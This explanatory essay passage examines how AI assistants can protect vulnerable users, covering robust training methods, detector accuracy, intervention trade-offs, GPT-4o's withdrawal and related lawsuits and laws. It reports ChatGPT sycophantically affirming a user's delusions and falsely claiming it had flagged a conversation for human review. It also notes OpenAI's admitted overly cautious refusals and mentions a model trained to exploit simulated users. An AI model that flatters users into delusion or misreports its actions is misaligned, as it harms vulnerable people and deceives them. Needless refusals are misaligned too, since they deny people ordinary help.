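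Repeated use matters too. If each reply to a person in crisis has a 3% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 40 is

$$1-0.97^{40}\approx0.70$$

or 70%. Reducing the rate to 1% brings this down to 33%, so cutting the failure rate by two thirds only halves the number of people who get a harmful reply. If failures cluster in a few conversations, fewer people get one, but those who do get many, which is probably worse for someone with a delusion.

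These tests also score the assistant's replies rather than what happened to the person. The woman who confided in ChatGPT before her suicide had received the recommended advice, so many of the replies she got might have passed a test. If a stricter assistant annoys people in crisis, some may move to a companion app. The assistant's failure rate would then fall while those users got much worse replies than before.

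## Can training protect users whose vulnerability it cannot see?

Researchers who test assistants know which users are vulnerable because they invented or selected those users, but a company training an assistant usually doesn't know. Many vulnerable users tell nobody, and many are vulnerable for only a few weeks.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to draft emails and help with his work. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI, it was a useful tool for nearly two years. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) draws on the transcripts to describe how, in May 2025, ChatGPT then spent almost a month persuading him that the fate of the world was in his hands. A label based on his first two years of use would have classed him as an ordinary user.

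Even during a crisis, most of what a person writes may look ordinary. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users in a given week but in only 0.01% of messages. If those users wrote as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show these signs. They probably write more, which would make the true share lower.

A person's vulnerability changes over time, so a list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date. This is a problem for group DRO, which requires knowing each example's group. A company can instead train the assistant so that no sizable set of conversations goes badly, regardless of who is in it, or build a detector for vulnerability.

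### Worst-case training without labels

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a way to protect every group above a minimum size without knowing who belongs to it. The developer chooses only the smallest share of the data worth protecting, $\alpha$. Training then minimizes

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},\qquad C=\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)^2+1}$$

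where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is a threshold, much as in the formula for CVaR. Examples with losses below the threshold drop out, and squaring gives the largest losses extra weight. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this quantity is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up a share $\alpha$ or more. Lowering it therefore lowers a ceiling on the loss of every such group, including groups that nobody has thought of.

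In the earlier example, 98% of the data has a loss of 0.2 and 2% has a loss of 1.2. With $\alpha$ at 2%, $C$ is about 69 and the formula gives a ceiling of 1.2, which equals the small group's loss. The ceiling is looser when losses vary a lot within groups. Because the method weights examples instead of people, the same user's examples can get normal weight in March and heavy weight in May.

Hashimoto and colleagues also modeled the feedback loop mentioned earlier, in which badly served users leave. Write $\lambda_t$ for the number of a group's members using the product in round $t$, $\nu(R_t)$ for the fraction who stay when their average loss is $R_t$, and $b$ for the number of newcomers:

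$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t\,\nu(R_t)+b$$

Suppose that two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a month and that the fraction of users who stay each month is $1-R$, where $R$ is the group's loss. A group with a loss of 0.1 settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a loss of 0.5 settles at 2,000. The second group supplies half of the newcomers but only a sixth of the users, so it has less weight in ordinary training.

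In a simulation, two groups of equal size began with similar accuracy, and random fluctuations were enough to start the loop. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, one group had almost disappeared from the data. Robust training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 online workers, who retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Among those typing African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction fell slightly in the other group. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers and did not follow anyone over time.

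The people an assistant harms most may not stop using it. Someone in a suicidal crisis might leave if the assistant brushes them off, but someone whose delusion it confirms may chat more and rate every reply highly. That user's share of the data would grow while their measured loss stayed low, so this method would not protect them.

### Searching for patterns in the errors

Adversarial reweighting looks for errors that have something in common. In the method of Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, one model learns the task while a second, the adversary, learns to predict where the first goes wrong. The adversary sees each example's features and correct answer, but not the person's group. It gives example $i$ a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which becomes a weight:

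$$w_i=1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_{j} f_j}$$

Each of the $n$ examples keeps a weight of at least 1, and an example with twice the average score gets a weight of 3. The first model then trains on the weighted examples, the adversary searches for the remaining errors, and the two steps repeat.

Lahoti and colleagues tested it on predicting people's income, law school admission and whether defendants would reoffend. The table gives results for the worst-off group by race or sex. Each result is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows DRO tuned for the best overall result.

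| Task | Ordinary training | DRO | Adversarial reweighting | Accuracy of guessing race from the other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 90% |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 94% |
| Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 61% |

Adversarial reweighting helped a little on the two tasks where race could be inferred from the data, but not on the third. Lahoti and colleagues do not claim that it helps groups whose membership can't be inferred from the data. Applied to an assistant, the method might find a cluster of failures among users who write about being watched, but it couldn't find a suicidal user whose messages look like everyone else's.

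*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a simpler procedure. The developer trains an ordinary model, collects the examples it gets wrong, gives them extra weight and trains a second model. The procedure needs no group labels in the training data, though a small labeled set helps the developer choose the settings.

The procedure could backfire if applied to raw preferences. In the example of the coded messages from neighbors, the first model would predict that everyone prefers the questioning reply. All its errors would then be cases where someone preferred agreement, and only 8% of those would come from the deluded users. If the developer gave the errors five times the usual weight, preferences for agreement would rise from 21% to 58% of the total weight, and the second model would favor agreeing with everyone. The procedure makes sense only if an "error" is a conversation that went badly for the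 user, and identifying those conversations requires a better measure than the user's own choice.

### Hidden groups in preference training

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, brought the idea to language models. Reinforcement learning often uses a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect. They added a classifier to the critic that sorts conversations into two groups, and trained it to make the difference between the groups' average rewards as large as possible. The assistant then trains to maximize

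$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two groups' average rewards and $\beta$ sets how much a gap between them costs. Sorting and training alternate, so the groups can change as the assistant improves.

Human judges compared answers from Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, when trained with the new method and with standard reinforcement learning. On harmful requests, they preferred the new method's answers in 39% of comparisons and the standard answers in 26%. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 29% and 11%. Most of the gain came from the new method's use of hidden groups. When the team removed the groups, GPT-4 rated the two methods about equal on harmful requests.

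Penalizing the gap can also reward making one group worse off. With $\beta$ at 1, average rewards of 8 and 4 give a score of $6-4=2$, while 5 and 4 give $4.5-0.25=4.25$. Lowering the first group's average from 8 to 5 therefore raises the score, even though the second group gains nothing.

Zheng and colleagues also reduce the penalty for drifting from the starting model for the group that does badly, so that the assistant can explore. This is risky if the reward is wrong for vulnerable users. In the earlier example of a deluded user who rewards a harmful reply, halving the drift penalty would raise the chance of that reply after training from 36% to 97%.

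### Noise, trolls and hard questions

Bad scores have many causes besides vulnerability. A user may press the wrong button, a troll may give good answers low scores, and some questions have no good answer. Training that concentrates on the worst scores can end up focusing on these cases. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group, and they advise against using their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice.

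Lahoti and colleagues tested this by flipping correct answers at random in the income data. DRO, set to protect groups that made up at least 20% of the data, did about as well as adversarial reweighting until more than 20% of the answers were wrong, then got much worse. Adversarial reweighting is partly protected from random errors because they have no pattern for the adversary to learn. It would be less protected from trolls who target one topic, or from a whole category of hard questions.

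Outlier-robust versions of DRO discard a small share of the highest losses, on the assumption that they are mistakes, and then focus training on the highest losses that remain. Suppose a million ratings include 5,000 that are pure noise, with a loss of 3, and 700 from people the assistant serves badly, with a loss of 2. All other losses are below 1. If the developer discards nothing, the worst 700 ratings are all noise. Discarding the top 0.5% removes only the noise, so the worst 700 remaining ratings are the ones from people the assistant serves badly. Discarding the top 0.6% removes those ratings too.

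For a group this small, the developer would have to know the share of the data that is noise to within less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the badly served people had higher losses than the noisy data, the method would discard them first. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

A few reliable labels would help tell vulnerable users from noise. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a method that learns from a small labeled set to guess the groups of the other examples, then applies group DRO using those guesses. Clinicians could label a few thousand conversations to provide the small set. A model trained on those labels would be a detector of vulnerable users, and the company would have to accept its errors.

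### How often an alarm is right

Two numbers describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the share of vulnerable users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it leaves alone. If a fraction $p$ of users are vulnerable, the chance that a flagged user really is vulnerable is

$$\frac{p\times\text{sensitivity}}{p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The table applies this to the 0.07% of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, with a sensitivity of 90%.

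| Per million users | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users flagged | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Vulnerable users missed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Other users flagged | 9,993 | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 6% | 39% | 86% |

Because unsafe conversations are rare, a detector that is 99% accurate with ordinary users is still wrong in 94% of its alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It hasn't published its detectors' sensitivity or specificity. Georgetown Law (2025) criticizes the company for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

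A detector that is right about only 6% of the users it flags is a poor basis for suspending an account or calling someone's family, but it may be good enough for training. Vulnerable users are about 85 times as common in the flagged group as among users overall. If an update like the one in the first example lowered vulnerable users' wellbeing by 8 points and raised everyone else's by 0.2, average wellbeing in the flagged group would fall by 0.29 points. A company that applied group DRO or a welfare floor to that group would notice the harm, even though most people in it were not vulnerable. It would still miss harm that affected only the 70 vulnerable users the detector did not flag, who are probably the ones who hide their condition best.

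Detectors of subtle harm are far from this level. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes GAUGE, a system designed to detect replies that deepen a child's distress without containing anything openly toxic. GAUGE takes the probabilities that a language model gives to several emotion words as it writes, averages them over the reply, and measures how closely the result resembles a pattern learned from harmful dialogues. This adds only 2–3% to the running time.

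GAUGE ranked a harmful dialogue above a safe one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard, Meta's standard safety filter. If the scores for harmful and safe dialogues follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 67% would catch only about 4% of harmful dialogues while wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. To catch 90% with the same rate of false alarms, it would need to rank the harmful dialogue higher about 99.5% of the time. GAUGE can also flag sympathetic replies as harmful, because "I understand why you feel hopeless" contains the same sad words as a reply that makes things worse.

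In a second test, using requests that are unsafe for children, GAUGE let through 6% of the requests and Llama Guard let through 97%. All of the requests were harmful, so the test could not measure how often GAUGE would block harmless ones.

### The signals in Allan Brooks's chats

Some cases are much easier to detect. Adler, whom Fortune (2025) describes as a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed Brooks's conversations with his permission. They run to more than a million words. Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional wellbeing and released in March 2025.

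*Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The classifiers behind these figures measured the chatbot's behavior, so they could have flagged a problem even if Brooks had hidden every sign of distress.

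One case chosen because it went badly can't establish how accurate such an alarm would be. ChatGPT was unusually sycophantic that spring, and a contented user planning a novel might have received just as much agreement. Suppose the classifier flags 85% of replies in a delusional conversation and 40% in an ordinary one. A single flag would then be weak evidence of delusion, but over 200 replies the expected counts would be easy to tell apart, at 170 and 80. A company could measure the real rate for ordinary conversations by running the classifiers on a random sample.

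Brooks also reported the problem himself. When he asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened, it claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "severe psychological impact", which made his vulnerability visible to anyone who read the email. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered.

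At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company also had not committed to using the classifiers it had helped build.

OpenAI describes AI judges that now review millions of conversations in several languages and find problems that users complained about, problems suggested by a change in tone, and problems that users did not seem to notice. Ratings never reflect this last group, so the judges could catch some of what user feedback misses. But the experiments on written complaints showed that AI judges can make the same mistakes as the assistant.

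### Age prediction

Age is easier to predict than a crisis because it changes slowly and many users are young. If 10% of users were under 18, 91% of the users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be minors. OpenAI estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18 to extend its teen protections to people who have not given their real age.

But knowing a user's age is little help in telling whether they are in immediate danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT did not warn parents as it should have. These warnings go to parents whose accounts OpenAI has already linked to their child's, so the company did not have to guess the user's age, but it still had to recognize the crisis and act on it.

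### Following a person over time

A detector can be more accurate if it combines evidence from many messages. With 0.07% of users affected, the odds start at about 1,428 to 1 against any given user being affected. Suppose a user's messages repeatedly contain a weak sign, such as a mention of not sleeping, that is 1.5 times as common among people becoming manic as among others. One such message barely changes the odds. If each message were independent evidence, 18 in a row would bring the odds to about even, since $1.5^{18}\approx1{,}478$.

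Messages from one person are not independent, of course. A new parent may mention lost sleep in all 18. And because people recover, old evidence has to fade. One way to do this is to keep a running score

$$S_t=\delta S_{t-1}+\ln(\mathrm{LR}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{LR}_t$ is how many times as common the latest message would be among people in crisis as among others, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the old score that survives each message. Even odds require a score of about 7.3. With $\delta=0.95$, the same faint signs would reach it after 45 messages. With $\delta=0.9$, the score would level off at about 4.1 and never get there. With no fading at all, the system might treat someone as ill for years after a single bad month.

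OpenAI's version uses short safety summaries, which carry information about risk from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI reports that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% in tests about harming others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

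The company ran these tests itself, and the accuracy score leaves room for mistakes. If a summary wrongly records that a crime novelist is planning a murder, the error could affect every later conversation.

An assistant doesn't always need a stored record to recognize a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues trained a model to exploit simulated users who were hard to tell apart after one message but easy to tell apart after two. A company could use the same cues to protect people, and an assistant can get more evidence by asking a worried user one more question. This only works within a conversation, so it wouldn't have connected the several weeks of chats in which Brooks's delusion grew.

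### Human reviewers

There would be too many alarms for humans to check. At 99% specificity, the detector in the table would raise about 12.7 million alarms a week across 1.2 billion weekly users. If a reviewer can read 100 conversations a day, five days a week, the company would need about 25,000 reviewers. At 99.9% specificity, it would need about 3,900.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when users seem to be planning to harm others, the company sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. When users express suicidal intent, it says, ChatGPT itself directs them to a crisis line. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up.

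Human review also exposes private conversations to strangers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. The project isn't a crisis service, so users lose some privacy without getting help. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company collecting the data must inform users.

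Contractors who review ChatGPT chats don't see usernames, but summaries from ChatGPT's memory can give them more context about the person, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). Opting out of training doesn't remove eligible earlier chats. Following someone across conversations makes a record useful for spotting a slow decline, but also makes it hard to anonymize. People who fear that strangers will read it may also stop telling the assistant how they feel, which would leave the detector with less evidence.

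## What does protecting vulnerable users cost everyone else?

Most of a detector's alarms are false, and they leave users worse off when the assistant acts on them. A novelist working on a suicide scene gets a hotline number instead of help, and someone who mentions a bad day gets a colder reply. Anyone whose chat goes to a human reviewer loses some privacy. Some of the people who lose the most are themselves vulnerable, since an assistant that is dangerous for one lonely person may help another.

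### Safeguards that suit almost everyone

Some protections don't require the company to identify vulnerable users. If an assistant never affirms a false belief, people with delusions are safer and people with bad business plans get better advice. The downside is small, but someone whose former partner really is following them may feel hurt if the assistant seems to doubt them. The assistant can usually avoid this by asking what happened before taking a view.

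Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, propose a code of such default behaviors and test whether models follow it. Among other things, an assistant should admit to being an AI when users treat it as a person, and it should not flatter them, go along with false claims, claim to have feelings or coax people into chatting longer. The team took 969 opening messages from real chats, or rewrote them from real chats, and checked the replies of 26 models. Grok 3 broke the rules in 67.3% of checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, in 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are more capable than Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks but broke the rules more often, in 19.2% and 28.6% of checks. (These rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the team chose messages that had tripped up older models.)

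A company can apparently remove most of these habits without making its model less capable, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether users like the result. Few people would miss being misled about whether they are talking to a machine. But the code also prohibits assistants from expressing emotion or presenting themselves as a source of comfort to someone in distress, which many people want them to do. Huang and colleagues partly allow for this by letting an informed adult override the defaults, for example by asking for role-play, though a person with a delusion could also ask for this.

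Ending a conversation or alerting a relative, by contrast, can help only someone in danger, and it burdens everyone else whose chat triggers the safeguard.

### When acting on an alarm pays

Let $q$ be the chance that an alarm is right, $B$ the benefit of acting on a correct alarm and $C$ the cost of acting on a mistaken one. Acting pays on average if $qB>(1-q)C$, or

$$\frac{B}{C}>\frac{1-q}{q}$$

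When about 6% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example, each correct intervention comes with about 16 mistaken ones. Intervening then does more good than harm only if the benefit of a correct intervention is more than about 16 times the harm of a mistaken one. If 39% of alarms are correct, the benefit has to be more than only about 1.6 times the harm.

Showing a crisis line's number easily passes this test if all it takes from other people is reading time. At 10 seconds each, the 16 mistaken referrals take less than three minutes in total. Calling someone's mother is much harder to justify because it could cause a family row or reveal a secret.

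A view that gives priority to the worst-off sets a lower threshold. Suppose a person in crisis is at 1 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, and alerting a relative would raise them to 3. The 16 people affected by mistaken alerts are at 8. By the plain average, the alert is justified if each of the 16 loses less than 2/16, or 0.125 points. If we instead add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing, as in the earlier example of prioritarianism, each can lose up to 0.26 points, so the benefit has to be only about 8 times the loss from each mistake. Under strict maximin, the alert would be justified however much the 16 lost, provided none of them fell as low as 1.

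This assumes that the people flagged by mistake are doing well, but many would be grieving, ill or depressed. If those 16 people have a wellbeing score of 3 instead of 8, the square-root rule requires the benefit to be about 13 times the loss, which is close to the original ratio of 16.

It also assumes that acting on a correct alarm helps. But an alert can bring in an abusive parent or lead to a frightening visit from the police. If the alert sometimes lowers the person in crisis from 1 to 0 instead of raising them to 3, the table shows how much each of the 16 people, again starting at 8, could lose before the alert stopped being worthwhile.

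| Chance that a correct alert backfires | Plain average | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.03 | Never worthwhile |

At 50%, the alert is still worthwhile by the plain average if it burdens other people very little, but not by the square-root rule, even if it doesn't burden them at all. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore doesn't always support more intervention, because it also gives extra weight to the harm a clumsy intervention does to them.

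A company can avoid much of this trade-off by having the assistant ask a question first. Suppose it gently asks whether the user is thinking of suicide, and 80% of people in crisis say yes, along with 5% of the others. Of 17 alarms, 1 correct and 16 mistaken, an average of 0.8 correct and 0.8 mistaken ones would remain. Half of the remaining alarms would be correct, so a more drastic step would be worthwhile if it helped a person in crisis more than it harmed someone who wasn't. The question would miss the 20% of people in crisis who say no, so they should still get a careful reply.

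### Unwanted referrals

Referring users to a crisis line can make them feel rejected or afraid, which is a bigger drawback than the time it takes to read a phone number. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals when they seek mental health support from chatbots, a clinician warned that just giving a crisis number could make someone feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Some people also fear what will happen if they call. US crisis lines may trace a caller's location or send the police when they believe someone is in imminent danger, and this sometimes causes harm.

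*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out that people in crisis often turn to chatbots because human help is scarce. If the assistant ends the conversation at three in the morning, they may have nobody else to talk to. But the assistant can give them a crisis line number and keep talking.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that people can be expected to turn down a referral at first, yet neither laws nor the usual safety tests specify what a chatbot should do next. A chatbot that repeats the phone number after every message may drive the person away, but if it drops the subject, it may never return to it. A good counselor would probably ask why the person doesn't want to call, which would also reveal whether they had already tried.

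### Altman's two statements

In an August 2025 post quoted by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play "but a small percentage cannot", and that ChatGPT should not reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. He called user freedom a core principle but said the company also felt responsible.

In October 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. It planned to allow erotica for verified adults around December.

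OpenAI twice delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, mentions warnings about emotional dependency and an age detector with a 12% error rate. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company now wants to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides.

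Even a perfect age check would not have solved the problem Altman described in August, because many of the people who cannot tell reality from fiction are adults, as Allan Brooks was.

The other restrictions have also been hard to tune. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". It did not say how common these were, so outsiders can't tell how much they affected ordinary users.

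### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The fiercest protests were over GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Altman admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on in their work. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice.

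When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that newer models had adopted what people liked about the model and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company did not present the retirement as a safety measure, but it had earlier named less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's advantages over GPT-4o, and it sent sensitive chats to other models for safety reasons.

The 0.1% figure understates the loss because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most users could not have chosen it. If 1 user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. At ChatGPT's size, even 0.1% of users would be several hundred thousand people. An average over all users hides their loss, just as it can hide the harm to people with delusions.

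Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o show what the protesters thought they were losing. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many also resented having no choice, and one user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equal alternative. Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about finding a replacement.

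Some of these people were vulnerable and believed GPT-4o was helping them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said it had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) describes another post titled "4o saved my life. And now it's being shut down".

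We can't tell from these posts how many people the withdrawal harmed. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Intense protest could also be a sign of the dependence that OpenAI was trying to reduce. In the deactivation experiment described earlier, giving up AI made people less lonely, so some of the protesters may have been better off a few months later. Others may have lost the only support they had, but nobody seems to have tracked how the protesters fared.

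It is also not clear that the newer models are less caring. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. They had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
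| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ in empathy by more than chance could explain. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the judge rated as better left to a professional. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

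These results suggest that a company can make a model much better at noticing danger without making it less empathetic, but they don't refute the protesters. The researchers told all three models to be warm, and nearly all the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A ten-turn script also can't reproduce months of shared history. Wu found that 63% of the posts that cited such a history as a reason to keep GPT-4o also cited trust or the relationship.

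Withdrawing a model may get harder with time. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that once users are attached to a model, later safety updates become politically or commercially difficult. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it. If the company had fixed the model's sycophancy in the first month, far fewer people would have had a relationship to lose. Altman seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to Fortune, he said a week before the model's retirement that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

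### Courts and legislatures

Companies don't make these choices alone. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then confided in it, and that it eventually helped him kill himself. OpenAI replied that his misuse of the product had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025).

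In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine suit with a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also lists Brooks's suit. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) says in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. A separate federal case, about a man who killed his mother and then himself, is also going ahead after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

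Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent. GPT-4o's defenders would call some of this behavior warmth.

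Lawsuits push companies toward caution because a bereaved family can sue, while a user needlessly lectured about hotlines can't. Customers push companies the other way and can get results faster. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of their protests, whereas the Raine suit, filed the same month, may take years.

Legislators have mostly chosen safeguards that burden other users little. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has a similar referral rule and requires reminders to users of any age that the chatbot is not human. A reminder every three hours hardly affects someone who wants a recipe but reaches people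 who chat all night. Neither law requires companies to alert relatives or the police.

Newer proposals would go further. In October 2025, Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. The ban would also take them away from teenagers who benefit. A Saving Human Connection Act reached Nebraska's legislature in January 2026, and New York's senate has considered another bill, which Huang and colleagues cite as a sign of public concern.

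### The recall argument

How much harm should it take to justify such measures? Huang and colleagues concede that the known cases of extreme harm are few and can't establish the risk statistically. But manufacturers commonly recall other consumer products after only a few deaths linked to their design, they argue, and chatbots deserve the same caution. (Attorneys involved in such cases helped them to develop their code.)

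Linking a death to ChatGPT's design is difficult because some users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect. A defender of the recall argument can answer that investigators don't need statistics when they can see how a product failed. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide is evidence of a defect, like a broken crib, although it can't show whether the person would have died anyway.

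The other reply is that benefits must count too. Parents can replace a dangerous crib with a safe one that does the same job, so they lose little in a recall. But an assistant that talks one person into a delusion may have helped many others to see a doctor in time. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, juries already weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

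The result of that test depends on the safeguard. Training an assistant not to flatter people or confirm their delusions is like recalling a product to repair a defect. Users lose little, so a few deaths may be enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model that people rely on is more like taking a medicine off the market. Regulators sometimes do that when a drug kills a few patients, but they first ask how many it helps and whether those patients have an alternative. For GPT-4o, this would require finding out how many people it was helping, which can't be done by counting angry posts.
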